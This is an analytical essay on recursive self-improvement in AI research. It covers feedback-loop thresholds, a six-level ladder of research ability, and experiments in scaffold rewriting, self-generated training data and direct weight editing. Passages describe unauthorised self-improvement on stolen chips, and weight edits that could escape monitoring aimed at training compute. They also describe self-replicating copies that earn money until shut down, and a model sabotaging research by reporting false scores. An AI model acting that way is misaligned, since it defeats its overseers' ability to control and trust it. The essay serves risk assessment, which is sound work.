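They set r to 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index, which makes the third number about 6.5. The middle number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

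To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. By the end, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The paper concludes that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining, but is getting stronger and could become so soon.

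The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%. But the threshold may also be too high. If r were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the threshold would fall to about 8%, slightly below the estimated 9%. The authors also expect recent gains in capability to be worth more to researchers than earlier ones, so the value of each point could have risen above the average towards the end of the 16 points. Chan and colleagues rely on this analysis when they write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

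A loop that falls short of the threshold can still have a large effect. By the paper's figures, the current loop is about 60% as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. Each extra 1% of research effort from new staff or chips eventually brings another 0.6% through better AI, which brings a further 0.36%, and so on. The total, including the original 1%, is 2.5%, so feedback of this strength would more than double the effect of the added staff or chips in the long run. The doubling in the speed of progress that METR later found at Anthropic therefore does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

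### The cases for and against a runaway

People who expect a runaway feedback loop start from the size of the workforce that AI could supply. Today's leading companies employ thousands of researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI reaches expert level in AI research at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. They argue that AI progress would slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers, so adding a thousand times as many should speed it up at least somewhat. The AI workforce would also keep growing. Even at the current rate of efficiency gains, it would become 100 times larger within months or years, while the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

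They also have an answer to the shortage of chips. Past algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, so AI researchers could progressively speed up the steps that hold them back. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that software improvements alone have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. These papers are not fully independent, because Davidson co-wrote both, and he and Eth are also two of the 22 co-authors on the paper by Chan and colleagues, which appeared on 28 September 2026.

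Sceptics can point to a long record of diminishing returns in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI progress has not slowed so far, but staff and computing power were growing very fast, so this record is weak evidence of what would happen if only the AI workforce grew. Additional AI researchers would also compete for the same chips. Chan and colleagues accept that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible.

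Believers reply that researchers can already predict some behaviour of large models from small ones, and that AI might improve these predictions. This may be the most important disagreement. If small experiments can reliably identify which ideas will work at full scale, millions of AI researchers could be useful; otherwise, most of them would be waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to measure how far research labour can substitute for experimental computing power was inconclusive. Companies could test this by randomly assigning teams different amounts of each, but that would be expensive.

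The two sides also differ on what would accelerate. Many models of self-improvement track software efficiency, and Ord points out that they therefore model an "efficiency explosion" rather than rising intelligence. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that AI might improve very quickly at work that computers can check, such as optimising code, while progress elsewhere stays slow. Such a runaway would be less dangerous if it left AI poor at persuasion or long-term planning, for example. But it could still make AI extremely capable at hacking, and a very good optimiser might discover a learning method that made AI better at everything else.

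The supply of chips can also grow. More capable AI earns a company more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues think this economic loop is already operating at the level of individual companies, although it is slower than the software loop. It also faces obstacles outside the laboratory, such as local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

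The evidence does not settle whether g would be positive after full automation. That uncertainty counts against a developer who claims inability, because the developer has to give a reason to believe that the loop cannot run away at the model's level of ability, and the lack of proof that it can is not such a reason.

### Why L is not a property of the model alone

A developer cannot find L by studying the model alone. Two companies could run the same model and face different risks, because one has more chips for experiments, shorter training runs or a better way of testing ideas at small scale. L can also fall while the model stays the same. If engineers shorten a three-month training run to two weeks, a model that was safely below L in March may be above it in June. A rule-out based on premise 2 should therefore state its assumptions about the company's chips, generation times and division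 of labour. Much of this information is not public. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues could not find data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI models as researchers.

The same reasoning makes the unauthorised scenario, in which a model improves itself on stolen or rented chips, seem much less likely than the developer-led one. Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, so g is 0.1 and a runaway is possible in principle. In the growth equation, c is proportional to the number of chips raised to the power p. If a model had one ten-thousandth of a company's chips, a doubling in software that takes the company a year would therefore take the model about 250 years. The model would have to get many more chips before its research ability mattered much.

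In the developer-led scenario, the starting speed can matter more than the sign of g. A loop with g at −0.1 can never run away. But if AI made the whole research process ten times faster from the start, the first doubling would take about five weeks instead of a year. Each doubling would take slightly longer than the last, but software would still become a thousand times better in about 17 months. The self-accelerating loop in the table, with g at 0.1 and no initial speed-up, would take seven and a half years to improve software that much.

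Ord makes the same point without the equation. If AI made progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a year would bring a decade of human-only progress, along with many of the dangers of a runaway. If a bottleneck capped the speed-up at five times, safety researchers and regulators would still have only one year to deal with changes that would otherwise have taken five. So a developer that shows its loop is too weak to run away still has to defend premise 1, that this route is dangerous only if it leads to a runaway.

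## Levels of research ability the claim must exclude

To claim that a model is below L, a developer must specify what kind of research ability L stands for. The term "recursive self-improvement" is too loose to define it. Some leading AI companies use the term whenever AI helps produce better models, while others reserve it for AI that does this work fully autonomously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

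### Six rungs

This section divides research ability into six levels. The examples all involve choosing which documents to train a model on. A model reaches a level when it can do the work reliably, and cheaply enough for a company to use it.

| Rung | What the model can do | Example | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Complete coding tasks on request | Write a program that removes duplicate documents from a training set | Faster development under people |
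| (b) | Run a well-specified experiment of several days under direction | Train 20 small models on data with different amounts of duplication, restart any runs that crash and report the scores | Faster development under people, who check fewer of the steps |
| (c) | Do all the work of a junior researcher | Find out why one of the 20 models did unexpectedly well, design a follow-up experiment and explain the result to the team | Much faster development under people, and small unauthorised improvements by known methods |
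| (d) | Choose and carry out a research programme | Decide that data quality is holding the next model back, plan six months of studies and drop those that fail | Unauthorised improvement by the model, if it can get the chips |
| (e) | Replace a whole research team | Divide the work among copies, allocate the chips and deliver a finished successor | A loop without people |
| (f) | Exceed the best human researchers | Invent a way of learning from data that no human researcher had thought of | A loop without people, with results that people may be unable to judge |

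The main difference is between (c) and (d). Up to (c), somebody else decides what the work is for. A model at (c) that acted alone would have nobody to do this, but it could still follow published methods, for instance by fine-tuning a copy of its own weights. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a system called A-Evolve-Training that tried different training techniques on a 30-billion-parameter language model over four rounds, using the results to change its later experiments. People had given it the task, and the gains were modest. A model at (d) could look for new methods, while one limited to known methods would run out of them.

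The gap between (d) and (e) is smaller. A research programme yields one ingredient of a new model, and somebody has to combine many ingredients and decide which ones are ready. Even a thousand copies of a good researcher might coordinate this work badly.

Models also have uneven abilities. A model might write better chip-level code than any human engineer and still lose track of a three-day experiment. So a model reaches a rung only if it can do all of the work described there, and one superhuman skill is not enough to put it at (f).

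### How the published scales compare

Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from AL0 to AL5. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which proposes tracking the automation of AI research task by task. At AL0, AI adds nothing. At AL1, it is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up. At AL2, it speeds up parts of a task that a person drives. At AL3 ("collaborates"), it does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.

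The only level above AL4 is AL5, full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would identify a problem, determine what work it required, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D work at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5.

AL4 does not match any single rung, because the scale describes how much a person contributes to a task, not how hard the task is. A model that takes the lead in writing a program to remove duplicates is at (a), while one that takes the lead in choosing next year's research is at (d) or higher. Even AL5 would be unremarkable for restarting crashed training runs. The share of work at AL4 can therefore indicate a rung only if we know which tasks it includes.

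Epoch AI's proposal also supplies a list of tasks. It takes its name from O*NET, a database that divides about 1,000 jobs in the US economy into tasks, and it splits the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes these as phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
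3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, tests and hardware, and serve models to users.
5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Rungs (a) and (b) lie mostly in the third and fourth phases. A junior researcher also designs, analyses and communicates, and (d) adds the power to decide. When OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output into these phases, every category had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. This is weak evidence that the agents cannot plan, because OpenAI counted tokens, and a decision to commit a thousand chips may fit in one paragraph. OpenAI also says that its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but its models might be able to do more of this work than the company allows.

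The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, builds its forecasts around milestones. An "automated coder" could take over all of an AI company's coding. This is rung (a) taken to its limit, since people could still make every research decision. A "superhuman AI researcher", at rung (e), could do the job of the best human AI researchers, and a "superintelligent AI researcher", at rung (f), would be far better than any of them. None of these milestones corresponds to a junior researcher, which is rung (c). Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined, excluded that level.

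In October 2026 the research institute RAND published a taxonomy that sorts activities relevant to self-improvement, whereas the ladder sorts models by ability. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Setting an agenda belongs to (d) and designing a successor to (e), so no publicly known system had reached either level.

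*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, makes a simpler division between "weak recursion" and "strong recursion". In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to produce more iron. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. Strong recursion requires (e), and everything up to (c) is weak recursion. According to the essay, there is ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion.

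All these scales are based on how people do research. Epoch AI warns that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, and a list of human tasks would miss that progress. The ladder has the same weakness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) notes that AI systems already revise their own outputs, adapt their scaffolds and train on data they generate, and a model might do these things without reaching any particular rung.

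### Ability, share of work and speed

The rungs describe what a model can do. Companies increasingly publish two other quantities, the share of research work that AI does and the speed of progress, and the three are easy to confuse. OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, which came to a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day that its researchers worked. In September 2026, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for every human day, but an agent can run for three days and produce nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully described the figure as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

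A model can be very capable of research and still do only a small share of it. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. If a company went further and barred its staff from using its best model for research, the model would do none of the work but would be just as capable as before. Progress can also be slow even when a model is very capable. For example, a model able to replace a whole research team would achieve little if it ran on one rented machine.

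The reverse case, in which AI does a large share of the work but has limited ability, is closer to current practice. OpenAI's agents run for longer than its researchers work, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Doing a large share of the work may not speed up research much either. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If reviewers are already fully occupied, a model that writes twice as much code only adds to the code waiting for review.

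Research can speed up even when AI does very little of it. A company that buys many more chips may progress faster with the same staff and tools. Or a model might do 1% of the work and double the pace, if that 1% included discovering a much better training method. METR therefore had to separate AI's contribution to the acceleration at Anthropic from other causes. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reported METR's estimate that AI could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

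Each quantity matters for a different danger. A model that tries to improve itself without permission can rely only on its own ability. In the developer-led scenario, speed determines how long people have to check each successor, and the share of work done by AI determines how many places a misaligned model could leave a flaw. Benchmarks mostly measure ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

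The quantities should converge as automation advances. *Four views of AI automation* predicts that Claude will eventually take most of Anthropic's actions, and that measures of the model and measures of the company will then track the same thing. Until then, a low value for one quantity does not prove that another is low.

### The case for excluding a low rung

For the unauthorised scenario, the claim must exclude level (d), and a developer that can also exclude (c) has a margin of safety. People disagree about which level the claim must exclude for the developer-led scenario.

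People who set the level low think that most AI research is work a model can do on instruction. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an earlier essay on the website that published *Iron Makes Iron*, describes the work as optimising complex software, designing and testing experiments, and building the software through which people use models. The essay argues that much of this is software engineering. It predicts that the leading companies' effective workforces will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. On this view, a company does not need a model with good research judgement, because it already employs people who have it.

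Anthropic describes such a future in one of its three scenarios. In it, people keep control of the direction while AI continues to make them more efficient, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A model at (c) might be enough for that, because people still choose the direction.

The doubling that METR found is the best evidence for this side. It concerned progress on well-specified tasks, and *Iron Makes Iron* suggests that human researchers very often specified those tasks. If so, AI roughly doubled the speed of one company's progress without taking over the choice of research. The essay also warns that weak recursion could make capabilities rise faster over the next year than ever before, and could significantly increase the risks from the most capable systems.

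### The case for excluding only a high rung

The opposing view is that judgement limits research, so extra workers at level (b) or (c) soon stop helping. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a 2026 experiment by researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions, in which AI agents received the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on models, and computing credits. The agents read the literature, set up their machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

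The agents did badly at deciding which hypothesis was worth a week of computing power and at recognising when an approach had failed. More resources would probably not have helped, since neither agent spent half of its $3,000. Automated reviewers also warned them of many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents largely failed to fix them. This weakens the argument from many copies, because copies of a model with poor judgement may all pursue the same bad idea.

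But the agents worked without a supervisor, and in the developer-led scenario a staff member might have stopped the failing approach on the second day. The experiment is good evidence that these agents, most of them running Claude Opus 4.8, were below (d), but it provides little evidence about how much they could speed up a team that directed them.

The gap in judgement may also be closing. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports on TasteVal, which tests how well AI designs experiments and interprets their results. Its eight tasks come from real AI development, such as preparing training data, and 24 human experts provided the baseline. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat that baseline at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt. Partly because of this test, Jack Clark of Anthropic now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become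 possible in 2027 than in 2028. But TasteVal sets the problems in advance, so it measures the judgement that (b) and (c) require, not the choice of problem that begins (d).

The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that even fully autonomous self-improvement need not run away, because he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If he is right, a developer would not have to exclude even (e) to rule out a runaway. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs, which implies that it would only have to become about 1.7 times stronger. Naam also says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Because the two estimates differ so much, a developer could hardly base a safety claim on the more reassuring one.

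### Which rung the conclusion needs

Suppose a company has 100 people who are good at choosing research directions, and each can direct five junior researchers, who work on one project each. The company can then pursue 500 projects at once. A model at (c) is faster than a junior researcher and needs less explanation, so suppose each person can now direct 25 projects. With enough chips, the company can pursue 2,500 projects, and progress might become up to five times as fast. Further copies of the model would then add nothing, because the 100 people have no more time. A model at (d) can also choose research directions, so the company can remove this limit by running more copies of it.

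If research progress is limited by human judgement, a developer only has to exclude (d) to rule out a runaway. But if short training runs are enough to identify the good ideas, a model at (c), or even (b), could keep the loop going. A developer that excludes only (d) should therefore show that its own research depends on human judgement.

A fivefold jump could be dangerous even without a runaway. To rule out such a jump, the developer has to exclude (c), and perhaps also (b) if many copies working under direction could speed up research nearly as much. OpenAI can no longer exclude (b), since it said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

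Sabotage needs even less research ability. A model at (b) that runs experiments and reports the scores could report false ones. RAND's researchers point out that AI research agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. Both kinds of sabotage could happen even if no model reached (c).

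For the developer-led scenario, (c) is the most defensible level to exclude. Excluding only (d) would leave room for a large jump in speed, and some models are already at (b). But the wording "all the work of a junior researcher" is easy to evade. A model might do everything in the job except write memos summarising the findings, and the developer could then truthfully say that the model had not reached (c). Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need such memos if they can communicate with one another in other ways. A better test is whether the company's research would slow down if the model replaced its junior researchers.

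## Narrow routes to self-improvement that need little general research ability

A system can become more capable without doing all the work of a junior researcher. If an automatic test can score every change to the system, a program can try many changes and keep the ones that help, without anyone deciding which research questions are worth asking. A test of general research ability may not detect that a system can be improved this way.

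*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model's weights and the scaffold around them. An agent can improve through changes to either part or through more computation. The scaffold is ordinary code, so reviewers can read changes to it, and a company can later put a better model inside it. Every copy of edited weights keeps the improvement, but reviewers can't easily see what an edit does because weights are only numbers. Extra computation helps only while someone supplies it.

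### Rewriting the scaffold

Coding agents can work on their own scaffold because it is a program. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, has that agent modify its own code, and tests the result on coding problems. New agents that still work join the archive and can become parents in later rounds. The underlying model stays the same. On SWE-bench, a set of real software faults for agents to repair, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The system could not change how it chose parents and maintained the archive.

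Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the idea to an agent that does machine learning research. Their system, AIDE², repeats four steps:

1. An outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one.
2. The rewritten agent works on research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score, with a fixed budget in dollars for each task.
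3. The system grades its solutions on data that the agent never sees.
4. If the average grade beats the previous best, the rewrite becomes the version that the next round edits.

In eight days without human help, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that staff at Weco AI, the company behind the research, had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat theirs on four benchmarks not used in the run, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks used for selection. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which agents exploited flaws in the scoring fell from 55% to 32%, although nothing in the process rewarded this.

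The run shows repeated improvement, but not that one improvement makes the next one easier. The first two accepted rewrites came within six attempts, the other five took another 79, and the last 14 attempts produced none. The human-built agent did all the rewriting, so better research agents could not speed up the search. When Srikanth and colleagues used one of the discovered agents to do the rewriting, it kept finding improvements. But the results were noisy and further runs were too expensive, so the team could not tell whether it was better at rewriting than the human-built agent.

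Testing every candidate is the main cost. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, cites a study in which verification took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this cost with ELITE, a system in which an agent looks for weaknesses in its own code and writes several separate fixes, each starting from the same version. It then compares the fixes, works out which would combine well, and writes one new version that includes them. Simple checks confirm that the new version runs, but no coding benchmark influences what goes into it.

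ELITE raised an agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. In the same set-up, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 88.3%, which is fewer than two tasks more than ELITE. ELITE took less than a third as long as the Huxley-Gödel Machine and about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine. When Ren and colleagues removed the checks that the code runs, performance collapsed.

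A test of coding ability would have given some warning of these results, because the models that rewrote the scaffolds were strong programmers, but a test of open-ended research would not have. An agent can improve a research tool and still fail to produce a publishable paper. Claude Opus 4.7 did the rewriting in AIDE², while the agents that failed the Princeton and Stanford researchers' open-ended assignment mostly ran the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

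Scaffold changes can also make an earlier test result out of date. If a developer had set a threshold of 80% on those 60 tasks, the agent would have fallen short at its assessment, with a score of 60%, and crossed the threshold later with the same weights. Such changes don't always require a separate development project. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a system called Live-SWE-agent changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a task.

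### Searching for better programs

The same kind of search can improve the programs that developers use to build AI. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this. An engineer supplies a working program and a function that scores it, so the Gemini models that propose changes don't have to decide what is worth improving. The function scores each new version, and a database stores the promising ones, which later prompts include as examples.

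AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made a matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1% because the routine accounts for a small part of training. In addition, it found a small simplification in the circuits of Google's own AI chips.

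Gemini powered AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve made Gemini faster to train, so this was already a feedback loop, but a weak one. Ten successive 1% cuts would reduce training time by just under 10%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each cycle took months. The method also needs a scoring function that is quick to run and hard to cheat. It can find faster code for an existing calculation, but it can't easily find a better way to train a frontier model if scoring each attempt takes a full training run.

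An open-ended research test would not have detected this route either, because people chose the problems. A test of writing fast code for AI chips would have been more informative.

### Training on self-made data

Models can also produce their own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. A short training run on those notes produces an updated copy of the model, which answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for notes that lead to better answers. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.7% when it trained on notes written before the reinforcement learning. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger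 model, gave 46.3%.

The model therefore became better at teaching itself, but what it learned did not accumulate. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) notes that SEAL discards the updated weights after each episode, and that a later system, MetaRSI, retrains from the original model. When SEAL learned from a series of passages, it tended to forget the earlier ones.

In Absolute Zero, a method that Zhao, Wu and colleagues published in 2025, one model both writes and solves short programming problems, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model gets the most reward for writing problems that it can solve only some of the time, so the problems get harder as it improves. Without training on any outside problems, a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained an average of 10.2 points across coding and mathematics benchmarks. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter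 model gained 13.2, which suggests that stronger models benefit more. This is the clearest case so far of one round of training preparing the next, but the method is limited to problems that an interpreter can check.

More recent work extends the idea beyond problems with a single right answer. Huxiu describes a method from November 2026, Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning, that trains a system to choose which lessons from one task to pass on to later tasks. It rewards those choices based on how well the later tasks go.

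For all of these results, people wrote the training code and the model supplied text, problems and answers, so the model did not need to be able to do research. The small models in SEAL and Absolute Zero improved even though they would have failed almost any research test.

### Editing the weights directly

Training changes a network's weights by following gradients, which measure how each weight affects the error. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that a strong model can edit some networks without using gradients. They called this "weight-space programming" in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), which they class as a blog post, according to Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026).

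*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, at mathematics. Astra could run the small model a limited number of times on practice problems. It found that Qwen often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and traced this to a single direction in Qwen's internal activity, which parts of two layers were producing. Astra then subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

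The edit probably taught the model very little mathematics. Before the edit, 93.0% of its answers hit the token limit, and afterwards only 33.1% did. Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% by a different method. Claude edited the output layer to make the model's word choices more random and to change how likely it was to write "Wait" or end its thinking. The extra randomness, which a user can also get by changing a setting, accounted for about a third of the gain on its own. No edit helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. Kundu's ten experiments cost $83.38 in total for model use.

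Both experiments had a strong model edit a much weaker one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model access to its own weights. The model could read them, write code to change them and run itself up to 20 times, but could not use gradients. An automatic check compared the edited and unedited versions on practice problems the model could not see, and the model then chose whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

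The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Its best edit changed one kind of setting by the same amount throughout the network, which raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points. After the edit, fewer of its answers ran out of tokens. In a separate task, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of weights in a copy of the model with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The model found the damaged part and restored the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged version.

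Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions, but this is not evidence that one edit helped with the next. Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the previous one. Three unrelated edits would appear in ascending order of accuracy one time in six by chance.

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let a model's edits to its own weights accumulate. Qwen3.5-0.8B generated a change to its weights, and a fixed program tested the edited model on practice questions and kept the change if more answers were correct. The edited model then generated the next change. Accuracy rose from 11.8% to as much as 62.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500.

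This model showed almost no understanding of the edits it proposed. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69% were invalid. When the program listed the layers in order, 62% of the valid edits went to the first layer on the list. The model's full explanation for one edit was "The cost of one chair is $11." Random changes did about as well as a comparable version of the system on GSM8K, though with the same budget they found no improvement on MATH-500. Ling and colleagues also ran a version in which the original model kept proposing all the edits. This version did about as well on average, so the improved model was no better than the original at proposing edits.

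The large gains also came from the best of many runs. In runs that Ling and colleagues chose in advance, gains averaged 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 points on MATH-500.

Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that only their largest model could improve itself. Their 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The results probably differ because Fan's models had to judge their own edits, whereas Ling and colleagues had a program that rejected the bad ones. A simple selection program can make up for a lack of judgement, and any competent coding agent could write one.

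Some of this work does not need a language model. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) replaces the model that writes the edits with a fixed algorithm and applies it to networks, some with 27 billion parameters or more. Ordinary training often works as well as these edits. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models matched the accuracy of fine-tuning when they completed their edits to weaker models, and concluded that the method adds "legibility, not accuracy".

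For now, the method also has narrow limits. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) set models 42 tasks that involve reading or changing weights, and found that frontier agents cannot yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1, even though the same model had greatly improved Qwen in Kundu's work. Editing seems to work well when a network has one simple fault, such as repeating itself. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that other researchers found Astra, working without tools, could reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse on networks of 3,457.

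Weight editing still deserves attention in the unauthorised scenario, because a company watching for misaligned models training themselves might miss it if it looks only for the large calculations that training requires. Fan and colleagues' model only had to run as it does when answering a user, and each session behind its largest gains took a few hours on a single chip.

A test of research ability would have given no warning of the results with the 0.8-billion-parameter model, which cannot do research. It might have given warning of Astra's edit, since Astra had to form a hypothesis, run experiments and find a cause.

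### Getting more computation or more copies

An unchanged model can do more if it gets more computation, as experiments by Fan and colleagues incidentally show. With 4,096 tokens for each answer, the unedited 27-billion-parameter model got 22.4% of its practice problems right. With 16,384 tokens, it got 57.2% right on a different set of problems from the same collection. The comparison is rough because the problems differ, but the increase is about five times the gain from the model's best edit.

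More computation can also make up for a weaker method. Ling and colleagues' random search found nothing useful on MATH-500 when it used as much computation as the self-editing model. With about 70% more, it found an edit that nearly doubled the original score.

This gain lasts only as long as the system has the computation, and it makes the next round easier only if the system uses it to get still more computation, for example by earning money. Suppose each copy of a model earns 1% more per day than it costs to run and spends the surplus on new copies. The number of copies would double about every 70 days, without any copy becoming more intelligent. Growth would stop when the copies ran out of paying work or available chips, or when somebody noticed and shut them down.

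The skills involved are those of a programmer or a small business, not a researcher. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that an AI system that can write better code might also write code to replicate itself. In the developer-led scenario, the system doesn't even need to do this, because the company supplies the chips.

Evaluators would not detect this from a research test with one copy and one budget, so they have to repeat the test at several budgets and check whether the score is still rising at the largest one.

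### Whether the gains are small and soon level off

A developer could reply that none of this matters much because the gains are small, occur only on tasks that a computer can score, and soon level off.

The evidence on the size of these gains is mixed. A 1% cut in training time is small, but ELITE's 25.6-point gain on SWE-bench Pro is large. The weight edits produced the largest measured gains but probably added the least new ability, because they mostly stopped models from repeating themselves. Frontier developers have probably fixed such obvious faults already. No published experiment shows a frontier model improving its own weights in this way, and the gain was much smaller for the 27-billion-parameter model than for the 0.8-billion one. This part of the reply is therefore fairly convincing for weights but much less so for scaffolds.

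The claim about automatic scoring is only partly true. Nearly every system here used automatic evaluation to decide which changes to keep. ELITE used it only to check that the code ran, and it performed almost as well as the others. AIDE² used automatic scores, but its gains carried over to weather forecasting. Both still worked on tasks with measurable results, and nobody has shown that such methods improve a system's choice of research questions. But much of AI development has measurable results, including the speed of training code and the accuracy of a trained model.

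The limited evidence so far supports the claim that improvement levels off. Improvements in AIDE² did not come faster over time. Ling and colleagues' best models went on improving for another eight rounds, but typical ones made little further progress. None of these experiments comes close to showing that each round shortens the next, which runaway growth requires. But the experiments were short and cheap. The longest run described here lasted eight days, and a few academic groups and one small company did much of the work.

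A plateau also lasts only while the rest of the system stays the same. A scaffold that has reached its limit with one model may improve again with a better model. A company could combine several routes, for example by using a better scaffold to write better training data. None of the experiments here measured the combined effect.

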